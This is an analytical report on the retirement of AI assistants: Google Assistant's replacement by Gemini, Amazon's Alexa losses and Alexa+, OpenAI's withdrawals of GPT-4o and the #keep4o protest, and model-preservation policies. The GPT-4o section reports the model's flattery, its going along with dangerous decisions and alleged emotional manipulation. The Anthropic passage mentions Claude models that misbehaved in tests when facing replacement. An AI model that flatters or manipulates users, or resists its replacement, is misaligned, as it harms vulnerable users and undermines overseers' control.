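Gemini has the higher total, so a company that tested the two assistants this way could truthfully report that people were more successful with it. But requests for lights or timers now fail more than once a day instead of about once every three days. These failures are also more annoying, because people don't expect to be misunderstood when they turn on a light, and they notice at once when it happens. A useful test would report simple and difficult requests separately, with the time each took. Google could easily run one, since it operates both assistants.

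### What a successor saves, and who pays for the rest

Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, describes the change in one household with old and new devices. Google's own speakers, including the original 2016 model, moved to Gemini and worked fairly well, although the oldest ones can't run Gemini Live, the feature for longer spoken conversations. Nearly all his other equipment carried over, but one cheap smart plug stopped working.

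Speakers from other manufacturers did worse. The upgrade applies to a whole household's account, so Grush's JBL display lost full support for Assistant without receiving Gemini. It still controls his lights but more often fails to understand other requests. His Lenovo display hasn't received Gemini either, though some other owners' have. He advises owners of Sonos speakers to wait, because the upgrade can completely break Sonos's own voice commands. Google promises to bring basic Gemini features to all these speakers eventually. Grush also warns that the upgrade can't be reversed. One Reddit user planned to get around this by setting up a new "home" in Google's app, but liked Gemini and never tried the workaround.

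These problems are milder than those AI Pin owners faced. The Pin lost nearly all its functions, while most people with a Google speaker keep the device, the wake phrase, their account and their connected lights. But losses are harder to complain about when a product has a successor. Pin owners could ask for a refund because their device had stopped working. Someone whose speaker now mishears one command in ten has a less obvious grievance, even if they bought the speaker mainly to give it commands.

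Google pays for the new software and the computers that run it, but users have to spend time adapting to the change and sometimes buy replacement plugs and speakers. If 500 million people each spent 15 minutes learning what had changed and reconnecting their devices, that would total 125 million hours. Google has little reason to count those hours when it decides whether the old assistant is worth keeping.

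Google may also earn more from Gemini than it did from Assistant. When it introduced Gemini for speakers in October 2025, Google (2025) described a new service as one of four parts of its plan for the home. The basic assistant is free, but some features require a subscription called Google Home Premium. With the Advanced plan, for instance, a Google indoor camera can recognize a pet and report its movements by name. Google already sold a home subscription called Nest Aware, but the new one gives it another way to make money from people who talk to their speakers, provided enough of them want the paid features.

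### The Google graveyard

The "Google graveyard" is a popular name for the many products Google has ended. HotHardware used the term for 17 features that Assistant lost. Google has also ended products linked to Assistant. In 2019 it closed Allo, the app in which Assistant first appeared, and folded Google Express into another shopping service. Its Nest app, which controls thermostats and cameras, is next to close.

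A long list of discontinued products doesn't show that Google abandons products unusually often. A company that launches 300 products and ends 150 discontinues the same share as one that launches 20 and ends 10, but its list is much longer. Such lists also tend to mix products that disappeared with ones that Google merged or renamed, such as Google Now, Google Assistant's predecessor. Most Google Now users lost little when Assistant replaced it.

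It is more useful to compare how companies treated the people who were still using a product when it ended.

| Product | Warning before it stopped working | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Humane's AI Pin | 10 days | None |
| Cortana on Windows | About two months | Copilot or Voice access, mainly on Windows 11 |
| Google Assistant on phones | One month by email, 18 months from the first announcement | Gemini |
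| Google Assistant on speakers | More than eight months | Gemini |
| Nest app | About nine weeks | Google Home app |

On this evidence Google has behaved better than Humane and at least as well as Microsoft. The Nest app also shows that a shutdown with a replacement can be fairly painless. Slashdot's *Google Is Finally Retiring the Nest App Early Next Year* (2026), quoting Engadget, reports that settings and schedules will move to the new app automatically. Users have to download any video clips they saved before January 25, 2027. Google will automatically move subscribers on the first version of Nest Aware to Google Home Premium, which some of them may not want.

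The comparison covers only a few products, and a company can give generous notice and still end too many things. But Google replaced Assistant in an ordinary way. It cut features it described as little used, promised better quality, and then offered an AI successor, as Microsoft had done with Cortana. It was unusual to end a product that hundreds of millions of people were using, since companies generally end products that few people want.

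Google may still lose customers because of its reputation. Grush's article included a poll on what readers planned to do, and 19 of the 29 who had voted used Google's smart-home devices. Of those 19, eight planned to move to another company's system and six planned to accept Gemini. The sample is far too small to draw conclusions from, and readers of a gadget site are more willing than most people to change systems. A family with Google speakers in four rooms would have to replace all four to switch.

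## Alexa: kept by Amazon despite years of losses

Amazon, unlike Google, kept its voice assistant, even though it lost a great deal of money on the devices that run Alexa and laid off many of the people who worked on them. It rebuilt Alexa on large AI models and now offers it as Alexa+, which runs on many of the speakers people already owned.

Amazon released Alexa in 2014 in a speaker called the Echo. Owners could ask aloud for a song, a timer or the weather forecast, and Amazon answered at no charge for as long as the speaker lasted. By 2024 more than 500 million devices could run Alexa.

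### What the $25 billion includes

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents described in *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Kanebridge News. The business lost more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019. The *Journal* couldn't determine the losses before 2017 or after 2021.

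The $25 billion loss, often quoted as Alexa's, covers Amazon's whole devices business. That business also made Kindle e-readers, Fire TV sticks, Ring doorbells, a fitness band called Halo and a $1,600 home robot called Astro, which cost more than $1 billion to develop. Kindle and Ring made money, so if their profits counted toward the total, the other products must have lost more than $25 billion between them. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much of that was due to Alexa.

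The best-known figure for Alexa alone, a forecast loss of $10 billion in 2022, is less reliable. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* relayed it from Business Insider late that year. The internal data behind the story showed a $3 billion loss in one quarter for Worldwide Digital, a unit that included Prime Video as well as Alexa and the Echo. Video is expensive, so Alexa can't account for all of that loss.

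The layoffs of that autumn are better established, though people exaggerate them too. According to Fortune (2022), *The New York Times* reported that the devices division would bear the largest share of roughly 10,000 job cuts. Those cuts covered corporate and technology jobs across the whole company. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told employees that the company had already cut jobs in its devices and books businesses.

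### Cheap speakers, expensive answers

Amazon generally sold Echo speakers at or below the cost of making them, and sometimes gave them away. It expected to earn the money back when owners ordered goods by voice, subscribed to its music service or bought extras such as home security. Dave Limp, who ran the devices business, told the *Journal* in 2019 that "we make money when people actually use the device".

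The *Journal* compares this with how Gillette sold razors cheaply and made its profit on the blades. But Echo owners, unlike razor owners, never had to buy anything else. Google was also selling cheap speakers at the time, and Amazon's staff checked its prices constantly. One employee recalled colleagues asking whether the aim was to race Google to the bottom.

The plan also had no deadline for making a profit. A former devices executive said products launched in those years didn't need one, because the priority was to get the system into people's homes.

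### Downstream impact

Amazon had an internal measure, called downstream impact, that made these losses look smaller. It estimates a product's value from what its buyers later spend elsewhere at Amazon. A team of economists that included a future Nobel laureate developed it in 2011.

Measuring this is sensible because someone who buys a Kindle will very probably buy e-books too, and Amazon counts those sales under its books business. Judging the Kindle only by its own sales would undervalue it, and Amazon might wrongly stop making it.

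For the Echo, the estimates were much less reliable. The Echo team claimed credit for part of the revenue from Amazon Music, Prime memberships and shopping. According to people familiar with the business, the team used the top end of the estimated range when making its case to senior managers. Two teams could also claim the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both teams could take credit for part of the membership.

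As an example of how far this can distort the result, suppose Amazon loses $30 on each of the two gadgets and earns $50 from the customer's Prime membership. Each team estimates that its gadget brought in $20 to $40 of that $50, and reports $40.

| | Echo team | Fire TV team | Amazon as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the gadget | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Profit credited from Prime | $40 | $40 | $50 |
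| Result | $10 profit | $10 profit | $10 loss |

Both teams can show their managers a profitable product even though Amazon has lost money on the customer. If the customer would have joined Prime anyway, the true loss is $60. That is quite possible, because people who buy an Amazon speaker tend to already like shopping at Amazon.

A former Echo employee told the *Journal* that downstream impact "kept us all afloat all these years". Jassy, who succeeded founder Jeff Bezos in 2021, often asked managers to show how they would make a profit without counting it. Amazon said it would keep judging its businesses partly by how they help other parts of the company grow.

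### What people asked Alexa for

Former employees on the Alexa shopping team said that voice orders never brought in meaningful revenue. Amazon replied that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, a figure that would include anyone who had ordered just once, but it wouldn't say how often or how much they bought.

People mostly used Alexa to set alarms and check the weather. One former senior employee recalled the worry that Amazon had hired 10,000 people only to build "a smart timer". Setting a timer uses a little of Amazon's computing power and gives the user no reason to buy anything. Advertising might have helped, but spoken ads annoyed people, so Amazon limited them.

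Recent figures from Japan suggest these habits have lasted. An Amazon executive there said in October 2026 that customers had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). In the past year they had used it for more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions, such as turning on the air conditioning, and played more than 520 million hours of music on Echo devices. If each smart-home action answered one request, about a quarter of requests to Alexa were to operate something in the house.

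Music can bring in subscriptions, but Amazon has to pay for the songs, and many people listen through another company's service. Turning on a light earns Amazon nothing. These figures show that Alexa is a success with its users and why it lost money, since nobody would pay individually for the most popular requests.

### Why Amazon could keep paying

Amazon paid for Alexa with profits from its other businesses, chiefly retail and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. In 2025 AWS earned $45.6 billion of Amazon's $80.0 billion operating income, as Amazon (2026) reported in February. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $17.8 billion of $28.1 billion (Amazon, 2026). At that rate, AWS earns enough in about a month to cover the devices business's 2019 loss.

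The subsidy was much harder to afford in 2019, when Amazon's operating income was $14.5 billion and the devices business used up nearly 30% of what the rest of the company earned. Humane's investors would have closed a business like that or run out of money. Bezos was more patient, and people familiar with the unit told the *Journal* that he protected it. Amazon denies that he gave it special treatment.

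Amazon could cover Alexa's losses with profits from its other businesses, but Microsoft could have afforded to keep Cortana too. Amazon's managers have said that they wanted Alexa in as many homes as possible before working out how to profit from it. They regard Alexa as an achievement, and in Amazon's letter to shareholders Jassy lists it among the company's successful inventions, next to AWS and the Kindle. They also believed that a better assistant was coming, and by 2024 a group under the vice president Heather Zorn was building a new Alexa that Amazon could charge for.

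The other explanations are guesses, though some are plausible. Closing Alexa would have made hundreds of millions of speakers nearly useless, far more devices than the AI Pin's shutdown affected. Paying owners $20 for each of 500 million devices would have cost $10 billion, about two years of the reported losses. Amazon would also have damaged its reputation with people who buy groceries from it, and left Google to supply the speakers in their kitchens.

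Amazon may also want to stop another company's assistant from coming between it and its customers. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from shopping in its store. Jassy told analysts the next month that he expects Amazon's Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use there (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). That is a good reason to own an assistant now, but it can't explain the losses in 2018, when no such agents existed.

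Amazon gave up on other devices much sooner. It ended Glow, a video-calling gadget, in October 2022, a year after launching it, because the company lost money on each sale and didn't make it back afterward. It ended Halo in 2023 and the business version of Astro in 2024. In October 2026, shortly after announcing new Alexa devices, Amazon cut about 250 more jobs in its devices and services unit (Quasim, 2026, *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*).

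### Alexa+

Amazon announced the rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025, seven months later than the *Journal*'s sources had expected. It can hold a longer conversation than the old Alexa and carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding a free weekend in a calendar or booking a restaurant.

Some of the people building Alexa+ had doubted that anyone would pay for another subscription. Amazon largely avoided the question by including the service with Prime. When Amazon announced Alexa+, it cost $19.99 a month in the US, while Prime cost $14.99, so customers had little reason to buy Alexa+ by itself. Amazon used the same structure in Japan, where it launched Alexa+ on October 29, 2026. After a free trial period, the service will cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra with Prime, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

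Early users complained, as people do about Gemini, that Alexa+ was slow and sometimes failed at simple requests the old Alexa had handled. Amazon has still kept widening access. Prime members can use Alexa+ on Echo devices, tablets, a phone app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*).

It is hard to tell how many people use Alexa+. Amazon (2026) said in its October announcement of new speakers that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more. It didn't define the phrase, which could cover more than Alexa+. Over the previous year, more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping, which answers questions in Amazon's store. Some of them may never have spoken to an Echo, just as many of Cortana's 141 million users had only typed into a search box.

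Amazon presents the extra conversation as good news, and it partly is, since people once used Alexa as a timer. But a Prime member pays the same however much they talk, so each additional request adds to Amazon's costs and brings in nothing directly. Amazon doesn't publish the cost of running Alexa+, so the table uses two hypothetical prices per request. It shows the yearly cost of serving 100 million households if each made 300 requests a month, and if each made 900.

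| Cost of one request | 300 requests a month | 900 requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 1 cent | $3.6 billion | $10.8 billion |

Character.AI spent about a fortieth of a cent on computing per query, so the first row is plausible for simple requests. The second row is more likely for tasks that take the model many steps. Amazon would hardly notice the expense at a tenth of a cent, but at one cent the heavier use would cost more than the devices business lost in 2019.

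Alexa also uses computing capacity that Amazon could use elsewhere. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated in the twelve months to September 2026, mainly because it invested heavily in AI. AWS sales grew 39 percent in the third quarter. If AWS has more demand for machines than it can meet, each machine running Alexa is one it can't rent to a customer.

### Does Alexa+ earn anything?

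Amazon reports profits for North America, International and AWS, but not separately for Alexa. Its most promising evidence of Alexa's financial value is Jassy's statement that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50 percent more per order than those who don't.

That doesn't mean the assistant made them spend it. People are more likely to ask for advice when choosing a television than when buying toothpaste, and the television would have been the larger order anyway. Crediting the assistant with such orders would repeat the old mistake with downstream impact. Alexa for Shopping also differs from a speaker in the kitchen because its users have already opened the store and can see the goods. At the Tokyo launch, Amazon's presenter asked Alexa+ to recommend a raincoat and put the second suggestion in her shopping cart, the kind of order Amazon has been hoping for since 2014.

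The larger return could come from Prime, if Alexa+ persuades people to keep their membership. A household that makes 900 requests a month at a tenth of a cent each costs Amazon $10.80 a year. Prime cost $139 a year when Alexa+ was announced. Even if all of that were profit, Alexa+ would cover its cost only if about eight of every hundred members using it stayed because of it. The number would be lower if those members also shopped more, and much higher if each request cost a cent.

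### Wise investment or reluctance to accept a loss?

Amazon cannot recover the $25 billion whether it keeps Alexa or closes it, so the loss is not a reason to do either, although research on sunk costs suggests that managers often treat past losses as a reason. The decision should depend on whether Alexa will earn more than Amazon spends on it from now on.

*Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI*, a commentary on the *Journal*'s article, defends the original decision (DSI is Amazon's abbreviation for downstream impact). It argues that voice was a bet on the next computing platform, and that Amazon's mistake was to keep hardware prices low after its devices were established in people's homes. The bet was reasonable, since Amazon had no successful phone and wouldn't need one if it owned the next platform. But the commentary doesn't explain how Amazon could have known that the bet had failed.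 Amazon had no timeline for profit, and DSI could make a losing product look like a winning one, so its managers could have gone on for another ten years without seeing a reason to stop.

Jassy has behaved more like an investor. He inherited the losses, closed products that couldn't pay for themselves, and kept Alexa when the technology was about to improve sharply. Companies with no speaker business to defend, such as OpenAI, are also spending heavily on assistants, so Amazon could want one for reasons other than its past investment.

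Hardware prices will be one sign of whether the strategy has changed. The new Echo Dot costs $99.99 and the Echo Studio $219.99, and *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) gives a starting price of $229 for the tablets. Amazon hasn't said whether these prices cover the cost of making the devices. If they do, it no longer has a loss to recover on each sale.

Prime renewals would be better evidence. Amazon could withhold Alexa+ from a random group of Prime members in a country where it has just launched, such as Japan, and compare their renewals and purchases with those of members who have it. If the extra revenue from members with Alexa+ were less than the cost of the computing, Amazon would be keeping it out of attachment. The test would take about a year, which is short compared with the more than ten years Amazon has already spent on Alexa.

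## GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored after protest and withdrawn again

OpenAI has twice withdrawn GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users liked best, while keeping ChatGPT itself available. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. People who lost it kept the same app, account and old conversations, but some were still protesting more than a year later.

### Removed and restored in August 2025

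On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Many users complained in a Reddit question session with Sam Altman that the new model was stupider. Altman soon agreed to let ChatGPT Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and it was back within days, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

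Altman also said that OpenAI would watch how much people used GPT-4o before deciding how long to keep it. People who used ChatGPT for free did not get it back.

In September, some subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model seemed to answer when they wrote about their feelings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. Users who had just won GPT-4o back started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

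### OpenAI's reasons for the second withdrawal

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since improved the personality of its newer models and let people adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

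ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* put this at roughly 800,000 people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. That is probably too high, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week.

A petition launched on February 2 argued that the percentage was misleading. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, and ChatGPT kept moving subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of the people who had the choice. That is still a small minority, but OpenAI's defaults probably made GPT-4o look less popular than it was, whereas Microsoft's taskbar had made Cortana look more popular.

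OpenAI did not mention flattery in the announcement, though the problem had worried the company before. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o praise almost anything users said and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI reversed the update within days and admitted that the replies had been overly supportive and insincere. Later that year, in describing its safety work on ChatGPT, it said GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

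This concern may well have influenced the decision, but OpenAI probably did not think GPT-4o was dangerous for everyone. It kept selling the model to software developers through its API, the service that lets other companies' programs use its models. It also let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company was more likely worried about people who had confided in GPT-4o for months.

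### What people lose when the model changes

After the retirement, people's old conversations remained in ChatGPT, but newer models wrote the replies. A model's manner comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A user can ask a new model to be warmer or to use more emoji, but it will only partly imitate the old one. Character.AI's users found the same when the company changed the models behind their characters.

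The change also disrupts people's work. Regular users learn which instructions a model handles well and build routines around its usual answers, and they have to redo much of this with each new model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one person who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and described its sudden removal as a heavy blow.

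For some people the loss was personal. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," even though the new model could read everything Rui had written.

Critics doubt that the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, tested that complaint and found that empathy had not changed. It also suggests understanding the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgment that the replacement was less capable. Both sides may be right, since people can miss a model even when its replacement is just as empathetic.

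### Studies of the protest

Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o, and Lai analyzed 1,482 English posts that carried it on X from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them into ten categories. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and 6 percent did both. More than half fit none of the categories.

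Lai then tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. Among posts that clearly complained about losing that choice, 31 percent also used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. There was no such difference in expressions of grief.

The result depends on very few posts. Only 31 used words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of those mentioned rights. The 41 posts with milder complaints about lost choice mentioned rights no more often than the rest. Someone who writes "forced" may already be thinking about rights, so both kinds of language could express the same anger. Lai calls the pattern suggestive and doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

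Wu collected far more material, 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to interpret, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. A post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
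| The manner and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared working history | 11% |

The relationship was the most common reason, but most posts that gave a reason didn't mention it. Only 2.3 percent of the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu infers that users doubted whether anything could replace the model. A simpler possibility is that people who found a good alternative stopped posting under #keep4o.

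### Replika and Soulmate

Researchers had seen similar grief among users of companion apps. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, removed the app's erotic role-play features but kept it running, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT when it withdrew GPT-4o. Lai summarizes a 2024 case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, who found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed.

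Soulmate, another companion app, closed altogether. Jaime Banks, who studied its users, found that they described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some saw their companion as a personality that could move, so they tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought it existed only in Soulmate and considered it permanently lost.

Many #keep4o posts resembled the second reaction. Lai thinks this is why so few of them mentioned moving to another company's chatbot. If the companion existed only in OpenAI's model, users could do nothing except press OpenAI to bring it back.

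Wu cites a study by Marita Skjuve and colleagues that followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks and found that relationships generally formed gradually. Even an equally warm successor couldn't have offered a year of shared history on its first day.

### How many people felt this way?

We can't tell from these studies how common such feelings were, because the people in them chose to speak up. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and Wu's from 6,270, about ten each. If 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o every day, Wu's accounts would equal less than 1 percent of them, and the 23,930 signatures on the main petition to keep the model by October 2026 would equal about 3 percent. Lai's 27 percent is a share of posts by committed protesters, not a share of GPT-4o's users. People also write for an audience on X, and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

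A hashtag campaign could also understate how many people missed GPT-4o, since many wouldn't admit in public that they missed a chatbot. 量子位 cites a *Forbes* report that some autistic users, who had relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words, were especially upset. Such users may not be well represented in the campaign.

Only OpenAI knew who was still choosing GPT-4o, so only OpenAI could have surveyed a random sample of them before the retirement and again a few months later. Without such a survey, the studies are good evidence that some people grieved and of the reasons they gave, but poor evidence of whether there were ten thousand of them or half a million.

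### Why the February protest failed

Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August. On February 28, more than 30 people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who lost GPT-4o | Most ChatGPT users | 0.1 percent of users a day |
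| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Substitute | GPT-5, released that day | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Lawsuits over ChatGPT | The first families were beginning to sue | Seven more suits filed in November |
| Result | Restored to subscribers within days | Retired on schedule |

The number of users probably mattered most. In August OpenAI withdrew a model that most of its users had talked to the day before, and it couldn't know how many would leave. By February it had six months of data. If 800,000 people had each been paying $20 a month and all canceled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month, less than 1 percent of its revenue at the time. OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini that day, and neither had GPT-4o's reputation for flattery.

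The substitutes helped OpenAI's case, since it could say it had fixed what people complained about in August. The notice it gave ChatGPT users is harder to defend. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, as TechBriefly (2026) recalled, and developers got three months. On November 18, 2025, OpenAI told them that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the API's copy of the version in ChatGPT, on February 17. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this applied only to the API, and that OpenAI had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. ChatGPT users then lost it four days before the developers did, with about a sixth as much notice.

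The lawsuits made restoring GPT-4o a second time less attractive. According to 量子位, the seven filed in November alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI never cited the lawsuits as a reason, but its lawyers would have had trouble explaining why it had brought the model back again.

The protesters' testimony may also have hurt them. The more movingly they described GPT-4o as a lifeline, the more it sounded like the emotional reliance OpenAI wanted to reduce. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety problem. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of first reactions across several languages, similarly argues that the chance to regulate such models effectively closes once attachment is widespread. The worry is legitimate,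 but a company could use it to dismiss anyone who was fond of its product. Many posts in Wu's study were about fair treatment, which OpenAI could have improved without keeping the model.

### Policies on retiring models

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, three months for specialized versions, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires shorter notice. It followed this policy with GPT-5, which developers will lose access to on December 11, 2026, six months after the announcement. But on October 14 OpenAI announced that the remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o would shut down on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is three months' notice rather than six, and that OpenAI gave no reason. Versions that customers have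 trained further on their own data will shut down the same day.

People who moved to the API to keep GPT-4o could no longer get the version they knew. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a permanent copy of the model's later updates, so the newest version developers can still use dates from November 2024.

The API's notice periods don't cover ChatGPT, where warnings have varied widely. GPT-4o's users got 15 days' notice. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. In November it set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, and users again complained that the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). #keep4o supporters had considered the line of models that included GPT-5.6 a poor substitute, so people may partly be mourning whichever model they are used to.

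Anthropic has gone further on preservation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records the answers. Its reasons include the loss to users, safety tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement, and the possibility that models have welfare of their own.

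Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the whole process. 量子位 reports that paying users could still use it, and that Anthropic gave it a blog after its interview answers expressed a wish to keep writing. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz judged that the commitments went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, though he wanted more done to preserve access.

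Saved weights are useless to someone who can't run them. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number. Each model needs machines ready to answer, even if hardly anyone uses it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it sets no date.

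When a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot does, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after the company withdraws it. GPT-4o's supporters want the same, and in July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version. It argued that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. Those ratings don't cover the harm alleged in the lawsuits. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could never correct or withdraw the model, and anyone could offer it to vulnerable people without safeguards.

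The coalition also made the smaller request that OpenAI promise not to delete GPT-4o while it decides. Keeping a private copy would cost OpenAI little more than the storage. 量子位 reported in October that the company had not replied.

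## Why some assistants end quietly and others do not

Few assistants have prompted a campaign like the one to save GPT-4o. The table compares GPT-4o with the other assistants covered so far and adds two that ended with little protest: M, which Facebook tested in its Messenger app, and a set of celebrity chatbots from Meta, Facebook's parent company.

| Assistant | Owner and main source of money | Default place | Successor | Notice | What users lost | Public reaction |
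|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, 2018 | Facebook, from advertising | No | M suggestions | 11 days | Help from human staff | News stories, little sign of protest |
| Cortana, 2020–24 | Microsoft, from its other products | Windows taskbar | Copilot | About two months on Windows | Voice commands, a phone app | Little sign of protest |
| Pi, 2024 | Inflection AI, from investors | No | None | Pi kept running | Its developers, unlimited free messages | Interest mainly in the Microsoft deal |
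| Celebrity chatbots, 2024 | Meta, from advertising | No | AI Studio | Apparently none | The characters | Mockery |
| Moxie, 2024–25 | Embodied, from investors and sales | Only assistant on the robot | OpenMoxie, which owners run | Days, then extended by weeks | The company's servers and support | Protest, then a partial rescue |
| AI Pin, 2025 | Humane, from investors | Only assistant on the device | None | 10 days | Nearly every function | Criticism in the press |
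| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI, from investors and subscribers | ChatGPT's default | GPT-5 | None | The model | Protest, model restored to subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI, from investors and subscribers | No longer | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 15 days | The model | Larger protest, model not restored |
| Google Assistant, 2026–27 | Google, from advertising | Most Android phones | Gemini | One month by email | Offline commands, some reliability | Complaints online |
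| Cursor, 2026 | Anysphere, then SpaceX, from investors and customers | No | Grok Build | A week to change one command | Its name and neutrality | Concern about neutrality |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Character.AI, from investors | No | Same app under a new owner, if the court agrees | App kept running | Favorite models, a say over who holds their chats | Complaints, objections from 42 attorneys general |
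| Alexa, since 2025 | Amazon, from retail and AWS | Echo speakers | Alexa+ | Not withdrawn | Some reliability | Early complaints |

### The cost of letting a product go

An owner may keep a failed assistant because ending it means warning users, answering complaints and perhaps paying refunds, while neglecting it seems to require no work or money.

Somebody has to pay for the computers that answer each request to an assistant. Facebook's M also needed people. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* reports that contractors answered M's users around the clock for more than two years, although only about 2,000 people ever had access.

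Alexa fits the explanation best, because closing it would have disabled hundreds of millions of speakers. Microsoft faced no comparable problem with Cortana, which most people had received free with Windows, but it still took more than four years to finish removing it, neglecting some parts while it removed others. The difficulty of removal may explain why Cortana and Google Assistant lasted as long as they did, but Microsoft and Google both went ahead with it in the end.

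Managers may also hold on to a product because of sunk costs, the money already spent on it, which economists advise ignoring. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people follow that advice. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a faster, cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have paid to finish the plane. Only 10 of 60 other students agreed to start such a project when the rival's plane was already on sale.

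The two psychologists also ran an experiment with real money at a university theater, where 54 people bought season tickets at a price chosen at random from $15, $13 and $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets each and the others about 3.3. The groups were small, the difference only just passed a lenient statistical test, and it disappeared in the second half of the season.

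Later studies mostly found the same effect. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled about 100 results. The average effect on decisions about continuing a project was 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person who had already spent money was keener to go on than about two thirds of those who hadn't. The effect grew as more time passed after the first spending, so it may be stronger for companies that have run an assistant for many years.

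But most of these studies used imaginary money, and many used students. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found the reverse effect when people invested real money. The more they had put in at the start, the less likely they were to continue. The same paper found the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios.

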